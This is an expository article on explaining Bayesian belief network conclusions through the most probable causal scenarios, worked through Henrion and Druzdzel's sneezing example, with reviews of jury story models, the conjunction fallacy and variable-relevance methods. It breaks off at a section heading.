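# Explaining a Belief Network's Conclusions by Comparing the Most Probable Causal Stories

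## Belief networks, scenarios and the sneezing example

A belief network, or Bayesian network, represents uncertain knowledge as a graph and a set of probabilities so that a computer can reason with it. The nodes of the graph are variables, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether a test came back positive. Arrows connect the nodes, usually from cause to effect. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes whose arrows point to it. A user enters the evidence, which is the observed values of some variables, and the program calculates the probability of another event given that evidence. Diagnosis has been a common use. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) describes one network for faults in aircraft gas turbines and another that covers about sixty diseases of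 the lymph nodes.

A belief network gives its answer as a single number, which can be a sum over thousands of combinations of events. Scenario-based explanation is meant to make that number intelligible by showing the reader only the few most probable causal stories that fit the evidence. The stories are sorted into those in which the conclusion holds and those in which it fails, with reasons why one is more probable than another. Henrion and Druzdzel (1990) proposed this approach in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, which they wrote at Carnegie Mellon University.

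### A correct answer that users cannot follow

By 1990 the builders of expert systems had learned that accuracy was not enough to win users over. The best-known warning came from MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on bacterial infections. *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) describes an experiment in that project which showed that physicians were very reluctant to take a machine's advice when they did not understand how it had reached it. Enthusiasm for probabilistic programs also faded, even though one early system for acute abdominal pain averaged over 90 percent correct diagnoses, compared with 65 to 80 percent for expert physicians. Henrion and colleagues attributed this partly to poor interfaces and partly to crude assumptions, such as that a patient has only one disease at a time. Critics also complained that formal inference was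 so unlike ordinary reasoning that nobody could explain its results. Belief networks removed the crude assumptions but did not make the results easier to explain.

One response was to build machines that reason more as people do, with if-then rules and informal grades of certainty, so that an explanation could list the rules. Henrion and Druzdzel objected that there was surprisingly little experimental evidence that such schemes described human reasoning any better than probability did, and that a scheme that copied human reasoning would also copy its documented errors. They kept the probabilistic calculation and changed how it was explained, so that designers would not have to choose "between the unreliable and the inexplicable". After recording people thinking aloud about uncertain problems, they designed two kinds of explanation. One was the scenarios, and the other was qualitative belief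 propagation, which traces arrow by arrow whether a finding raises or lowers belief in each event.

An earlier project shows how useful an explanation can be. Henrion (1987), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, built a network of about 30 variables with a plant pathologist who advised apple growers on root disorders. For some typical orchards, the network's estimate of the value of a fungicide treatment was well below the expert's. After the analyst went through the reasoning with him in detail, the expert concluded that the network was right and revised his intuition. This example involves only one expert and one disagreement, and a human did the explaining. Still, the number alone would have given them no way to settle the disagreement.

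### Harry's network

Henrion and Druzdzel worked out their method on an example in which Harry suddenly starts sneezing in the house of a new acquaintance. He may be getting a cold or having an allergy attack, which a cat would cause. He then notices small paw marks on the furniture and, a little later, hears a small dog barking in the next room. The cold is the target, the event whose probability needs explaining.

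The network has seven variables, each either true or false:

| Event | What makes it happen |
|---|---|
| Cold | probability 0.08 |
| Cat in the vicinity | probability 0.1 |
| Dog in the vicinity | probability 0.1 |
| Allergy attack | a cat causes it with probability 0.8; nothing else does |
| Sneezing | a cold causes it with probability 0.9, an allergy attack with probability 0.9; nothing else does |
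| Paw marks | a cat causes them with probability 0.5, a dog with probability 0.5, unknown causes with probability 0.1 |
| Barking | a dog causes it with probability 0.5; nothing else does |

The figures for cold, cat and dog are prior probabilities, which apply before any evidence comes in. The prior probability of an allergy attack, calculated from the table, is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, the same as that of a cold. This fits the story, in which Harry would have thought the two about equally unlikely before he sneezed.

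A belief network turns these local figures into a probability for any complete state of affairs, known as a joint probability, by multiplying them. For Harry:

P(cold, cat, dog, allergy, sneezing, paw marks, barking) = P(cold) × P(cat) × P(dog) × P(allergy | cat) × P(sneezing | cold, allergy) × P(paw marks | cat, dog) × P(barking | dog)

The vertical bar means "given". For any network with variables x₁ to xₙ the rule is

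P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

where ∏ stands for the product over all the variables. What licenses the multiplication is the arrows that are missing. Once the values of a node's parents are fixed, the node is independent of everything else in the graph except its own descendants. If Harry knows whether there is a dog, his cold has no bearing on whether he will hear barking.

Independence also reduces the number of probabilities needed. Šutovský (2013), in *Explaining Inference on a Population of Independent Agents Using Bayesian Networks*, counts 11 for a five-variable medical network, where a table of all the combinations would need 31. Harry's seven variables would need 127 in a single table but only 15 in the network. The list above has only ten because it uses one further device.

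That device is the noisy-OR, a model in which each cause that is present can produce the effect independently of the others. The effect fails to appear only if every cause fails. With causes of strength p₁, p₂ and so on present, its probability is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

If Harry has both a cold and an allergy attack, he sneezes with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. The unknown causes of paw marks are represented by a *leak*, the chance that the effect occurs when none of the listed causes is present. The leak behaves like another cause that is always present. With a cat and no dog, the probability of paw marks is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. With both animals, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.775.

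The apple-tree network offers a small check on whether real causes combine so neatly. The expert had supplied eight probabilities for growth late in the season, one for each combination of three causes. Henrion found that a noisy-OR with four numbers gave almost the same probabilities. For late pruning in a warm autumn, for example, it gave 0.91 where the expert had said 0.9. The fit was looser for another symptom, where the largest gap was 0.15.

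### The sum for sneezing alone

Suppose Harry has sneezed and noticed nothing else. The probability that he has a cold given this evidence is called the posterior probability, and one can calculate it by listing scenarios. A scenario is a consistent assignment of values to the chosen variables that fits the evidence, told in causal order. The dog, the paw marks and the barking have no bearing on the cold as long as Harry has observed neither marks nor barking, so the scenarios only need to include the cold, the cat and the allergy.

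Three yes-or-no variables make eight combinations. Two of them drop out because they contain an allergy without a cat, and another two because they leave the sneezing without a cause. The probability of each remaining story is the product of the probabilities of its events:

| Scenario | Product | Joint probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, no cat | 0.08 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.0648 | 0.467 |
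| Cold, cat, allergy | 0.08 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.99 | 0.0063 | 0.046 |
| Cold, cat, no allergy | 0.08 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.0014 | 0.010 |
| No cold, cat, allergy | 0.92 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.0662 | 0.477 |

In the top row, 0.08 is the chance of a cold, the first 0.9 is the chance that there is no cat, and the second 0.9 is the chance that a cold by itself makes Harry sneeze. The four joint probabilities add up to 0.1388, which is the probability that Harry sneezes. The probabilities of the three stories with a cold add up to 0.0726. The posterior probability of a cold is therefore 0.0726 / 0.1388, or 0.52.

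This calculation is exact Bayesian inference. It adds up the probabilities of the scenarios that fit the evidence and in which the target holds, then divides by the total probability of all the scenarios that fit the evidence. But each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of scenarios, and Henrion and colleagues judge full enumeration infeasible beyond a dozen or so variables. Programs that compute exact posteriors in larger networks use the independences between variables to avoid full enumeration, and other algorithms search directly for the most probable scenarios.

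The method keeps only a few stories because a reader can follow far fewer than a computer can. This works well in Harry's case, where two stories, a cold without a cat and a cat without a cold, together hold 94 percent of the total probability. Each assumes one unlikely thing, and the two things are about equally unlikely. The story with a cold, a cat and an allergy assumes two unlikely things at once, so it adds little to the total.

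Even here, a reader who weighed only the two leading stories would put the probability of a cold at 0.0648 / (0.0648 + 0.0662), or 0.49. That is about three percentage points too low, enough to make a cold seem slightly less likely than not when it is slightly more likely. Henrion and Druzdzel's program, QIQ, guards against this by printing the exact posterior next to the stories, along with the combined probability of those it leaves out. The stories give the reader an approximate understanding of the posterior without changing its value. Henrion and Druzdzel's impression, which they did not support with a count of cases, was that many real cases resemble Harry's, with two to four scenarios holding most of the probability. They also warned that people who reason by scenarios can end up badly biased if they overlook a likely one.

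### Paw marks, barking and explaining away

When Harry notices the paw marks, the dog becomes relevant because it might have made them. If there is a cat, the probability of paw marks is 0.5725, the weighted average of 0.55 (no dog, weight 0.9) and 0.775 (dog, weight 0.1). If there is no cat, the same averaging gives 0.145. Multiplying each row of the table by the paw-mark probability that applies to it gives a total of 0.0138 for the stories with a cold and 0.0379 for the story without one. The posterior probability of a cold falls to 0.27.

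Then the dog barks. Only a dog can cause barking, so its presence is now certain, and the chance of paw marks becomes 0.775 with a cat and 0.55 without. The probabilities of the dog and of its barking multiply every story equally, so they cancel and can be left out. The stories with a cold now add up to 0.0417 and the story without one comes to 0.0513, so the probability of a cold rises back to 0.45.

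| Evidence so far | Cold | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sneezing | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Sneezing, paw marks | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Sneezing, paw marks, barking | 0.45 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The paw marks on the sofa affect the probability that Harry has a cold only because he knows he is sneezing. For someone who found the marks without knowing whether Harry was sneezing, they would be no evidence about a cold, and its probability would stay at 0.08. Given the sneezing, the marks make a cat more probable, and therefore an allergy attack. Since an allergy attack would explain the sneezing, a cold becomes less probable. This pattern is called *explaining away*. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, describe it as the confirmation of one cause of an event reducing the need to invoke alternative causes. The barking produces the same pattern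 again. A dog would explain the paw marks, so the probability of a cat drops from 0.82 to 0.62, which makes an allergy attack less probable and a cold more probable. If Harry had instead seen the cat right after sneezing, the probability of a cold would have dropped to about 0.11, slightly above its prior.

Two causes of the same effect do not always compete in this way. Henrion and Druzdzel worked out exactly when they do. Take two causes a and b that are independent of each other beforehand, and an effect c that somebody has observed. Evidence for a lowers belief in b when

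P(c | both) × P(c | neither) < P(c | a only) × P(c | b only)

For sneezing, the left side is 0.99 × 0 = 0 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For paw marks, the left side is 0.775 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08 and the right side is 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30. Both examples satisfy the inequality, as noisy-OR causes generally do. The inequality can reverse when an effect requires both causes. A fire requires both flammable material and a source of ignition, so if someone sees smoke, learning that flammable material was present may make a source of ignition more probable.

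One figure in the sequence differs from the published one. For the last step Henrion and Druzdzel print 0.44 for a cold and 0.56 for no cold, whereas the parameters as they state them give 0.448 and 0.552. Rounding does not account for the 0.56. The likely culprit is the leak. In their text, the 0.5 for a cat is the chance that the cat produces paw marks with every other cause absent, the unknown ones included. In his apple-tree paper Henrion had used another convention, in which the expert's figure for a cause already includes the leak, and the formula then has to avoid counting it twice:

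P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₀) ∏ (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p₀)

Here p₀ is the leak and the product runs over the causes present. Under this reading, the same parameters give paw marks a probability of 0.5 with one animal and 0.722 with both, and the final posteriors become 0.443 and 0.557, which round to the printed figures. The lecture slides *Building Decision Models* list both conventions, as compound and net parameters, and describe them as mathematically equivalent, though each requires asking the expert a different question. The program probably used the compound convention while the text described the net one. With compound parameters, the probability of a cold after the paw marks would be 0.28 instead of 0.27, and the figure for sneezing alone would not change.

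## How people use stories to judge uncertain evidence

Scenario-based explanation grew out of a 1989 study in which Druzdzel asked subjects to think aloud while working on small problems about uncertain events, then analysed the transcripts. Psychologists had already studied simple judgements at length, usually with one hypothesis and one observation, but they knew much less about how people reason when many events depend on one another.

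### Thinking aloud about Harry

In one task, the subjects had to say roughly how probable a cold was after Harry sneezed, and how the paw prints and then the barking should change his belief. Henrion and Druzdzel report that most subjects answered rather easily. The subjects judged a cold about as likely as not after the sneeze, less likely after the paw prints and more likely again after the barking, which is the pattern the network gives.

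The subjects reached these answers in two ways. Sometimes they traced the effect of a finding from one event to the next, such as from the barking to the dog and eventually to the cold. This approach became the model for qualitative belief propagation. More often they constructed a whole scenario. In one, a cold is making Harry sneeze, no cat is about, and the barking dog left the prints. Henrion and Druzdzel call these scenarios "quasi-deterministic" because each event in them either happens or does not. A subject could then judge how likely a cold was by comparing how believable the stories were with and without one.

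Although the first question asked for a probability, the subjects used numbers "almost not at all" and spoke in phrases instead. This did not surprise Henrion and Druzdzel, who pointed to a similar result from medicine. For *Critical decisions under uncertainty*, Kuipers, Moskowitz and Kassirer (1988) recorded three expert physicians thinking aloud about a difficult and risky decision.

The think-aloud study is weak evidence about people in general. Henrion and Druzdzel do not say how many subjects took part, who they were or how often each strategy appeared. Druzdzel's *List of Publications* classes the full report, *Towards process models of judgment under uncertainty*, as limited circulation. The task may also have encouraged subjects to reason with stories. Its text names the possible causes, reads like the opening of a story and gives no numbers to calculate with.

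### Jurors as storytellers

Research on juries provides much firmer evidence. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1987) present their story model of how jurors reach a verdict. A juror may listen to evidence for days. Each witness knows only part of what happened, the parts come out of order, and often nobody saw the critical moment or can testify to what the people involved were thinking. Pennington and Hastie propose that the juror copes by building a story of the events.

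The juror builds the story from the testimony, knowledge of similar events and expectations about what a complete story contains. An episode begins with an event that leads a person to form a goal and act on it, and the actions have consequences. Any of these parts can itself be a smaller episode. When a part is missing, the juror infers it. At the end of the trial, the judge explains the possible verdicts. The juror learns each verdict as a list of requirements and looks for the one that best fits the story. This can take deliberate thought, such as deciding whether a man who was "pinned against a wall" was "unable to escape", as a plea of self-defence requires. If the story does not meet all the requirements for a conviction beyond a reasonable doubt, the juror should acquit.

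In this model, jurors base their verdict on the story and only indirectly on the evidence. In most rival models, a juror either updates an estimate of guilt with each new piece of evidence or weighs the remembered evidence at the end.

Pennington and Hastie first tested the model by interviewing mock jurors. Those who chose different verdicts had built different stories from the same trial, but they understood the verdicts in much the same way and applied the same standards to them. Pennington and Hastie then used a memory experiment to test whether people build stories without an interviewer prompting them. According to OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011), which summarises the work they published in 1988, participants read 119 statements from a murder trial, gave a verdict and then took an unexpected memory test. Participants who voted guilty remembered more of the statements that belonged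 to the prosecution's story. They also claimed to remember more statements that followed from that story but had never been in the evidence. Participants who voted not guilty showed the same pattern for the defence's story.

This still left open the possibility that jurors reached a verdict on some other basis and then made up a story to justify it. To find out whether stories cause verdicts, Pennington and Hastie had to vary how easily people could build a story while keeping the evidence the same.

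### The same evidence in a different order

They used the trial of a man named Johnson, who had killed a man named Caldwell and claimed self-defence. A group of 130 college students listened to a taped summary of the evidence in 100 sentences, 50 for each side, and then chose between murder and not guilty. Each side's sentences came in one of two orders. *Story order* followed the sequence in which the events had happened, and *witness order* followed the sequence in which the original witnesses had testified. The prosecution always went first, as in a real trial. The percentages of students who voted guilty were:

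| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Every student heard the same 100 sentences, yet the conviction rate ranged from 31 to 78 percent. Putting the prosecution's evidence in story order raised the rate by 15 or 28 points, and putting the defence's evidence in story order lowered it by 19 or 32 points. If the groups were equal, each had only about 32 students, so each percentage could be off by about 15 points either way. The 47-point gap between the highest and lowest rates is still far too large to be due to chance in sampling.

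A belief network would give the same posterior probability of guilt in all four groups, because the order of the findings doesn't change the probabilities it multiplies. The experimenters introduced the muddle here, so it wasn't a sign of a weak case, although a juror might reasonably take a muddled account as one.

In later experiments, Pennington and Hastie found that people remembered the evidence equally well in every condition, which suggests that the structure of the story influenced their judgements, rather than how much they remembered. They also found that how people are asked for a judgement matters. When people gave one judgement at the end of the case, the story model described them better than Bayesian or running-adjustment models did. The reader of a scenario-based explanation is in a similar position, since they assess a single conclusion after all the evidence is in.

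The order experiment shares the limits of most mock trials. The students heard a tape of one case and did not deliberate. Other work by the same researchers includes an experiment, described in *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008), in which twenty students thought aloud about whether a company should pay punitive damages. Research assistants judged that fifteen of them relied mainly on a chronological narrative and three on the legal requirements, while two fitted no category. Nobody relied mainly on a list of arguments for and against. Only one of the twenty considered every legal requirement in the judge's instructions.

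### What makes a story convincing

Pennington and Hastie also set out what makes a juror accept one story over another. In the fullest version, which Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, apply to a famous murder trial, the principles are coverage, coherence and uniqueness. Coherence has three parts of its own. Most of these qualities have a rough counterpart in a belief network:

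| Quality of a story | What it means to a juror | Counterpart in a belief network |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The story accounts for much of the evidence | The story makes the evidence probable |
| Consistency (coherence) | It contradicts neither itself nor evidence the juror believes | A contradictory story has probability zero |
| Plausibility (coherence) | It matches what usually happens in the world | Its events and causal links have high probabilities |
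| Completeness (coherence) | It has all its parts, including motives | None |
| Uniqueness | No other story is also coherent | Rival stories have little posterior probability |

In scenario-based explanation, "coverage" instead means the share of the posterior probability that the displayed scenarios hold. A story can account for all the evidence and still hold only a small share of the probability.

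The Simpson trial shows how plausibility depends on the listener. The prosecution told a single story with a timeline, from a violent marriage to a killing at about 10:15 p.m. and a hurried return home. The defence offered several stories, including one in which a racist detective planted blood evidence. Hastie and Pennington suggest that African American jurors found this story easier to construct and believe because they knew of many more cases of police misconduct. In a belief network, jurors with different experiences of the police would have different prior probabilities for planted evidence, and each could reason correctly from their own prior. Hastie and Pennington describe their analysis as speculative, and they had little information about the actual jurors.

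The order experiment fits the uniqueness principle less well. Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident in their verdicts than the others, but they should have been the least confident if two coherent stories leave a juror uncertain. Pennington and Hastie took this as a sign that the strength of the alternative story matters, but acknowledged that they had not predicted the result. Perhaps people feel sure when a case is easy to understand, even if they see that both sides have a good story.

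A weak rival story can even strengthen the story it opposes. Hastie cites an experiment by McKenzie, Lee and Chen in which mock jurors convicted more often after hearing a weak defence story than after hearing none. A juror might sensibly infer that a defendant with a better story would have told it. Without some such inference, hearing an unlikely account of the defendant's innocence is no reason to think guilt more probable.

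In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington acknowledge that jurors who judge evidence this way give too much weight to a story's consistency and plausibility, compared with an ideal judge of evidence. They give too little to the credibility of the sources and the strength of the chain of inferences from evidence to conclusion. Four trial judges whom Hastie and Pennington observed working on the same kind of material also built narratives, but spent much more time on credibility and on these chains. Four judges are too few to establish a difference, but the observation suggests that people can learn to check the stories they build.

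### When detail makes a story better and less probable

Completeness has no counterpart in the table because it pulls against probability. A juror finds a killing more believable once there is a motive for it. But a story in which Johnson killed Caldwell out of wounded pride can be no more probable than the bare claim that Johnson killed Caldwell, since the bare claim is true in every case in which the longer story is true. For any two events,

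P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A story with ten events, each with a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, has a probability of about 0.35. Adding five more such events lowers that to about 0.21, although the longer story may read better.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people readily break this rule. They described Linda, a bright, outspoken 31-year-old woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the combination, an error Tversky and Kahneman called the *conjunction fallacy*.

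Linda's description only makes feminism fit her character, but another of their experiments, with professional forecasters, used a causal story. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The geometric means of the estimates were 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, and the forecasters judged the combination more than three times as probable as the suspension itself.

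Critics have objected that people may read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman had tried wording the option as a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, and 57 percent still chose the combination, so misreading explains some of the effect but hardly all of it. Asking for counts instead of percentages reduced the effect more. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of respondents gave the combination the higher figure. When they asked how many men in a group of 100 fitted each description, only 25 percent did so. Picturing individuals seems to make it easier to see that one group lies inside another.

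In 1980, Tversky and Kahneman studied what they called *causal schemas*, the patterns of cause and effect that people fit information into. They asked 165 people whether it was more probable that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. The probabilities are equal if blue eyes are equally common in the two generations. Seventy-five people said they were equal, but 69 thought the inference from mother to daughter was stronger, and 21 thought the reverse. People who see a difference tend to trust an inference more when it runs from cause to effect.

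Causal schemas also affect which numbers people use. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, a cab has caused an accident at night and driven off. Of the city's cabs, 85 percent are Green and 15 percent are Blue. A witness, who identifies the colour correctly 80 percent of the time, says that the cab was Blue. The probability that it was Blue is

0.15 × 0.8 / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.41

The typical answer was 0.80, as if the proportions of cabs did not matter. In another version the two companies had equally many cabs, but Green cabs were involved in 85 percent of the accidents. The calculation is the same, yet typical answers fell to around 0.6. The 85 percent now suggested that Green drivers were careless, so people could fit it into the story.

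People who reason by stories also give too little weight to stories they haven't thought of. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this with a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. People who saw the full diagram assigned a probability of 0.078 to "all other problems", the category for anything not in the diagram. Another group saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. The first group had given those three branches a total of 0.39, so the second group should have given other problems about 0.47, but they gave only 0.14. Most of the missing probability went to the causes still shown in the diagram.

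People do not neglect alternative causes in every kind of judgement, however. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman (2010) compared predictions, from a cause to its effect, with diagnoses, from an effect to its cause. They told some participants that no other cause was present, which should make the effect less probable in a prediction and the cause more probable in a diagnosis. This information changed the diagnoses but barely changed the predictions, which suggests that participants making predictions had not been considering other causes. Harry's problem is a diagnosis, and its text names the alternative cause, so it is about as favourable a case as possible. This may partly explain why Druzdzel's subjects did so well on it.

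### Stories where nobody can calculate

In these experiments, probability is the standard, and departures from it count as errors. Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett (2023), in *Conviction Narrative Theory*, argue that many everyday decisions have no such standard. They call these situations *radical uncertainty*, where nobody can list all the outcomes or put probabilities on them. Examples include a virus mutating, a government making an unpredictable choice, or an inventor coming up with something no one had thought of. They think that people in such situations use narratives in place of probabilities.

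They introduce their theory by contrast with a burglar who follows classical decision theory. The burglar puts the probability of getting caught at 0.2, with a value of −8, and the probability of getting away at 0.8, with a value of +3. The expected value of the burglary is

0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 3 = 0.8

which is above zero, so the burglar breaks in. Johnson and colleagues ask where a burglar would get these numbers. On their account a person adopts a narrative that feels right as an explanation of the situation, runs it forward to imagine what each choice would lead to, and chooses according to how the imagined futures feel. People also pass narratives on to one another, so a person can draw on what others have worked out. A couple who see their quarrels as the result of temporary stress will imagine a different future from a couple who see them as a clash of values, and will act differently.

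A narrative can give people the conviction they need to act, which a probability does not. Tuckett and Nikolic (2017) emphasise this need for conviction in *The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty*, an earlier statement of the theory. Someone who starts a business must keep going for years without knowing whether it will succeed, and a good story may sustain that effort better than an accurate estimate would.

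Tversky and Kahneman's results do not refute this theory, because they come from problems with a definite right answer. Johnson and colleagues accept that probabilities suit the gambles psychologists use in the laboratory. But where there is no right answer, it is hard to show that a narrative has helped someone. The feeling that a story is right misled the forecasters about Poland, and nothing in the theory guarantees that this feeling is more reliable for harder problems. The journal published the article with 27 commentaries, one of which argued that the theory would benefit from a richer formal model. Without such a model, it is difficult to predict which narrative a person will adopt or to say when the choice is a mistake.

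A defender of probability can also reply that people can assign a degree of belief to any event they can describe, as the plant pathologist did for his apple trees. This is true of events that somebody has thought of. Johnson and colleagues' best point is that someone has to decide which causes and outcomes to include before anyone can calculate, and the calculation doesn't help with a cause that was left out.

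### Letting the network choose the stories

Henrion and Druzdzel faced the same tension three decades before Conviction Narrative Theory. They knew that psychologists had mostly studied stories as a source of bias, but they also had transcripts in which people reasoned quite successfully with stories. Their explanations use causal stories because people prefer them, but the reader does not choose the stories. The network generates them and calculates their probabilities, so that those shown give a reasonable guide to how probable the conclusion is.

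This directly remedies some of the errors above. A network doesn't weight a story more heavily for being complete, so the story in which Harry has both a cold and an allergy attack gets little weight, even though it gives two causes for his sneezing. The network also takes into account the stories in which the conclusion is false, including ones the reader would not have thought of. And it uses prior probabilities in full, even when they have no obvious place in a causal account, as with the proportions of cabs.

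The remedy works only for causes that someone has put in the network. If Harry sneezed because of pepper, and pepper was not in the network, no scenario would mention it, and the probabilities of the displayed scenarios and the remainder would still add up to one. The car experiment suggests that a reader would not notice the omission. A list of scenarios might even make matters worse, because people in that experiment gave the listed causes the probability that belonged to the missing ones.

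Pennington and Hastie's jury experiments did not test whether readers use the probabilities that come with stories, because the students heard two human accounts of a crime and no probabilities. Their verdicts suggest that readers will find scenarios easy to absorb, but also that the way a story is told can sway readers even when the facts stay the same. A reader comparing two scenarios on a screen may favour the one that reads more smoothly, whatever its probability. This problem bears directly on legal applications, because *A method for explaining Bayesian networks for legal evidence with scenarios* (Vlek, Prakken and colleagues, 2016) reports a story's quality, including its completeness, alongside the support it gets from the evidence.

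The think-aloud study has a similar limitation. It suggests that people often produce scenarios when they reason for themselves, which is a good reason to try scenarios as explanations, but it does not show that people learn more from them. In a preliminary experiment that Šutovský summarises, people who practised with scenario-based explanations understood a system's reasoning better than people who practised without explanations. They did not do significantly better than people who practised with explanations based on belief propagation, the less common strategy in the think-aloud transcripts.

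## Choosing the variables a scenario mentions

Before a program can compare stories, someone has to decide which variables the stories mention and how finely to divide their values. Both decisions can change which story is most probable, even though they don't change the posterior probability of the target as long as the network still sums over everything the stories leave out.

### How a likely hypothesis can lose

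Pearl (1987), in *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs*, imagines a person who fears a fatal disease, gets a test result that leaves an 80 percent chance of perfect health, and starts to think about holidays. Chajewska and Halpern (1997), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, retell the example with eight possible holidays, all equally likely if the person is healthy. Each complete story with good health must now name a holiday, so it has a probability of 0.8 / 8 = 0.1. The fatal disease rules out a holiday, so it has only one story, which has a probability of 0.2 and becomes the most probable. Pearl's original has ten trips at 0.08 each, and the disease again becomes the most probable story.

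The probability of good health is still 0.8, the sum of the eight stories' probabilities. Comparing the stories one at a time causes the problem.

The same problem can arise in medical diagnosis. Suppose a symptom leaves a probability of 0.6 for hepatitis and 0.4 for some other disease. If the network distinguishes hepatitis A from hepatitis B and the two are equally likely, each gets 0.3, and the other disease becomes the most probable explanation. Chajewska and Halpern use this case to show that the best story depends on the vocabulary. A reviewer of Shimony's *The role of relevance in explanation. I* (1993) gives a more extreme example, in which a wet pavement is due to rain with probability 99.9 percent and to a child with a water gun with probability 0.1 percent. If the rain is divided into 1,000 cases by wind speed, the child becomes the best explanation. Shimony (1991), in *A Probabilistic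 Framework for Explanation*, calls this the *overspecification problem*.

Harry's network has the problem too. After the sneeze alone, the probability of a cold is 0.52, but the leading story depends on what the stories mention:

| Variables in the story | Best story with a cold | Best story without a cold |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Cold, cat, allergy | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| All six unobserved variables | 0.38 | 0.24 |

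In the second row, the probability of a cold is spread over three stories, while only one story explains the sneeze without a cold. In the third row, each story also specifies whether there are paw marks. A cat leaves marks about half the time, so the probability of the cat story is split almost evenly between two stories. A house without animals seldom has marks, so the story with a cold and no animals keeps most of its probability. The most probable story changes twice, although the evidence and the posterior stay the same.

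### Why a program cannot leave out whatever it likes

A complete explanation is a story that gives a value to every unobserved variable. The one with the highest posterior probability is the *most probable explanation*, or MPE. The obvious way to avoid overspecification is to use a partial explanation, which gives values to only some of these variables. The program sums out the others by adding up the probabilities over all their values.

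However, as with Linda the bank teller, leaving out a detail never makes a story less probable. "Cold" has a posterior of 0.52, and "cold, no cat" has 0.47. "Harry sneezed", which only restates the evidence, has a posterior of 1. If a program could choose any variables and selected stories only for high probability, it would only repeat the evidence.

Partial explanations therefore need a restriction. One option is to require every story to include the same fixed list of variables, so that no story ranks higher just because it mentions fewer of them. Another is to let a story omit a variable only if a test shows that the variable is irrelevant. A third is to rank stories by a measure other than probability, such as explanatory power. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (2011) uses such a measure to prune less relevant variables.

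### What the graph allows a program to drop

The arrows and the evidence are enough to identify the safest variables to omit. *Efficient search for relevance explanations using MAP-independence in Bayesian networks* (Valero-Leal, Bielza and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of variable that a program can delete, along with their probability tables, without changing the target's posterior. The first kind is independent of the target given the evidence because of the graph's structure. The second kind is *barren*, meaning that neither the variable nor anything downstream of it is observed or is the target.

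When the sneeze is the only evidence, the dog and the barking can be left out because they are independent of the cold and also barren. The paw marks can be left out only because they are barren. They are not independent of the cold, since finding them would make a cold less probable. But until Harry knows whether there are any, the probabilities of marks and no marks add up to one in every story, so the variable has no effect. Once Harry has seen the marks and heard the barking, the dog appears in every story that QIQ prints.

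Pearl's first remedy, which was similar, allows an explanation to include only ancestors of the evidence, the variables from which a chain of arrows leads to something observed. This excludes the holidays, because a future trip does not cause a test result. The rule does not help with hepatitis A and B, because both cause the symptom. Pearl also thought the rule was too permissive, because with enough imagination one can connect almost any proposition to some observation.

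Deleting a variable on these grounds can still leave a reader unaware that it is worth checking. When the only evidence is that Harry has sneezed, the chance that he would find paw marks if he looked is 0.37. Finding them would lower the probability of a cold from 0.52 to 0.27, and finding none would raise it to 0.67.

*Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (Kwisthout, 2022) proposes a test that catches such cases. The best explanation is *MAP-independent* of an unobserved variable if it would stay the same whatever value that variable turned out to have. (MAP stands for "maximum a posteriori", the most probable assignment given the evidence.) "Cold" fails this test for paw marks. Valero-Leal and colleagues give an example in which A is true with probability 0.55 and C is an unobserved effect of A and B. If C is observed to be false, A is false with probability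 0.67. Observing B alone changes nothing, but once C is known to be false, the most probable value of A depends on B. A is then false with probability 0.79 if B is true, and true with probability 0.52 if B is false. Checking variables one at a time would therefore miss B's effect.

The graph also identifies *nuisance* variables, which are needed for the calculation but lie on no open path between the evidence and the target. An explanation that only traces how evidence reaches the target can leave them out, but they are poor candidates for omission from a scenario because comparing stories requires rival causes. After the sneeze, the cat and the allergy are nuisance variables, because the arrow from cold to sneezing is the only path between the target and the evidence. Summing them out leaves the 0.52 unchanged, but the story without a cold would then include no cause for the sneezing.

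### Shimony's test of irrelevance

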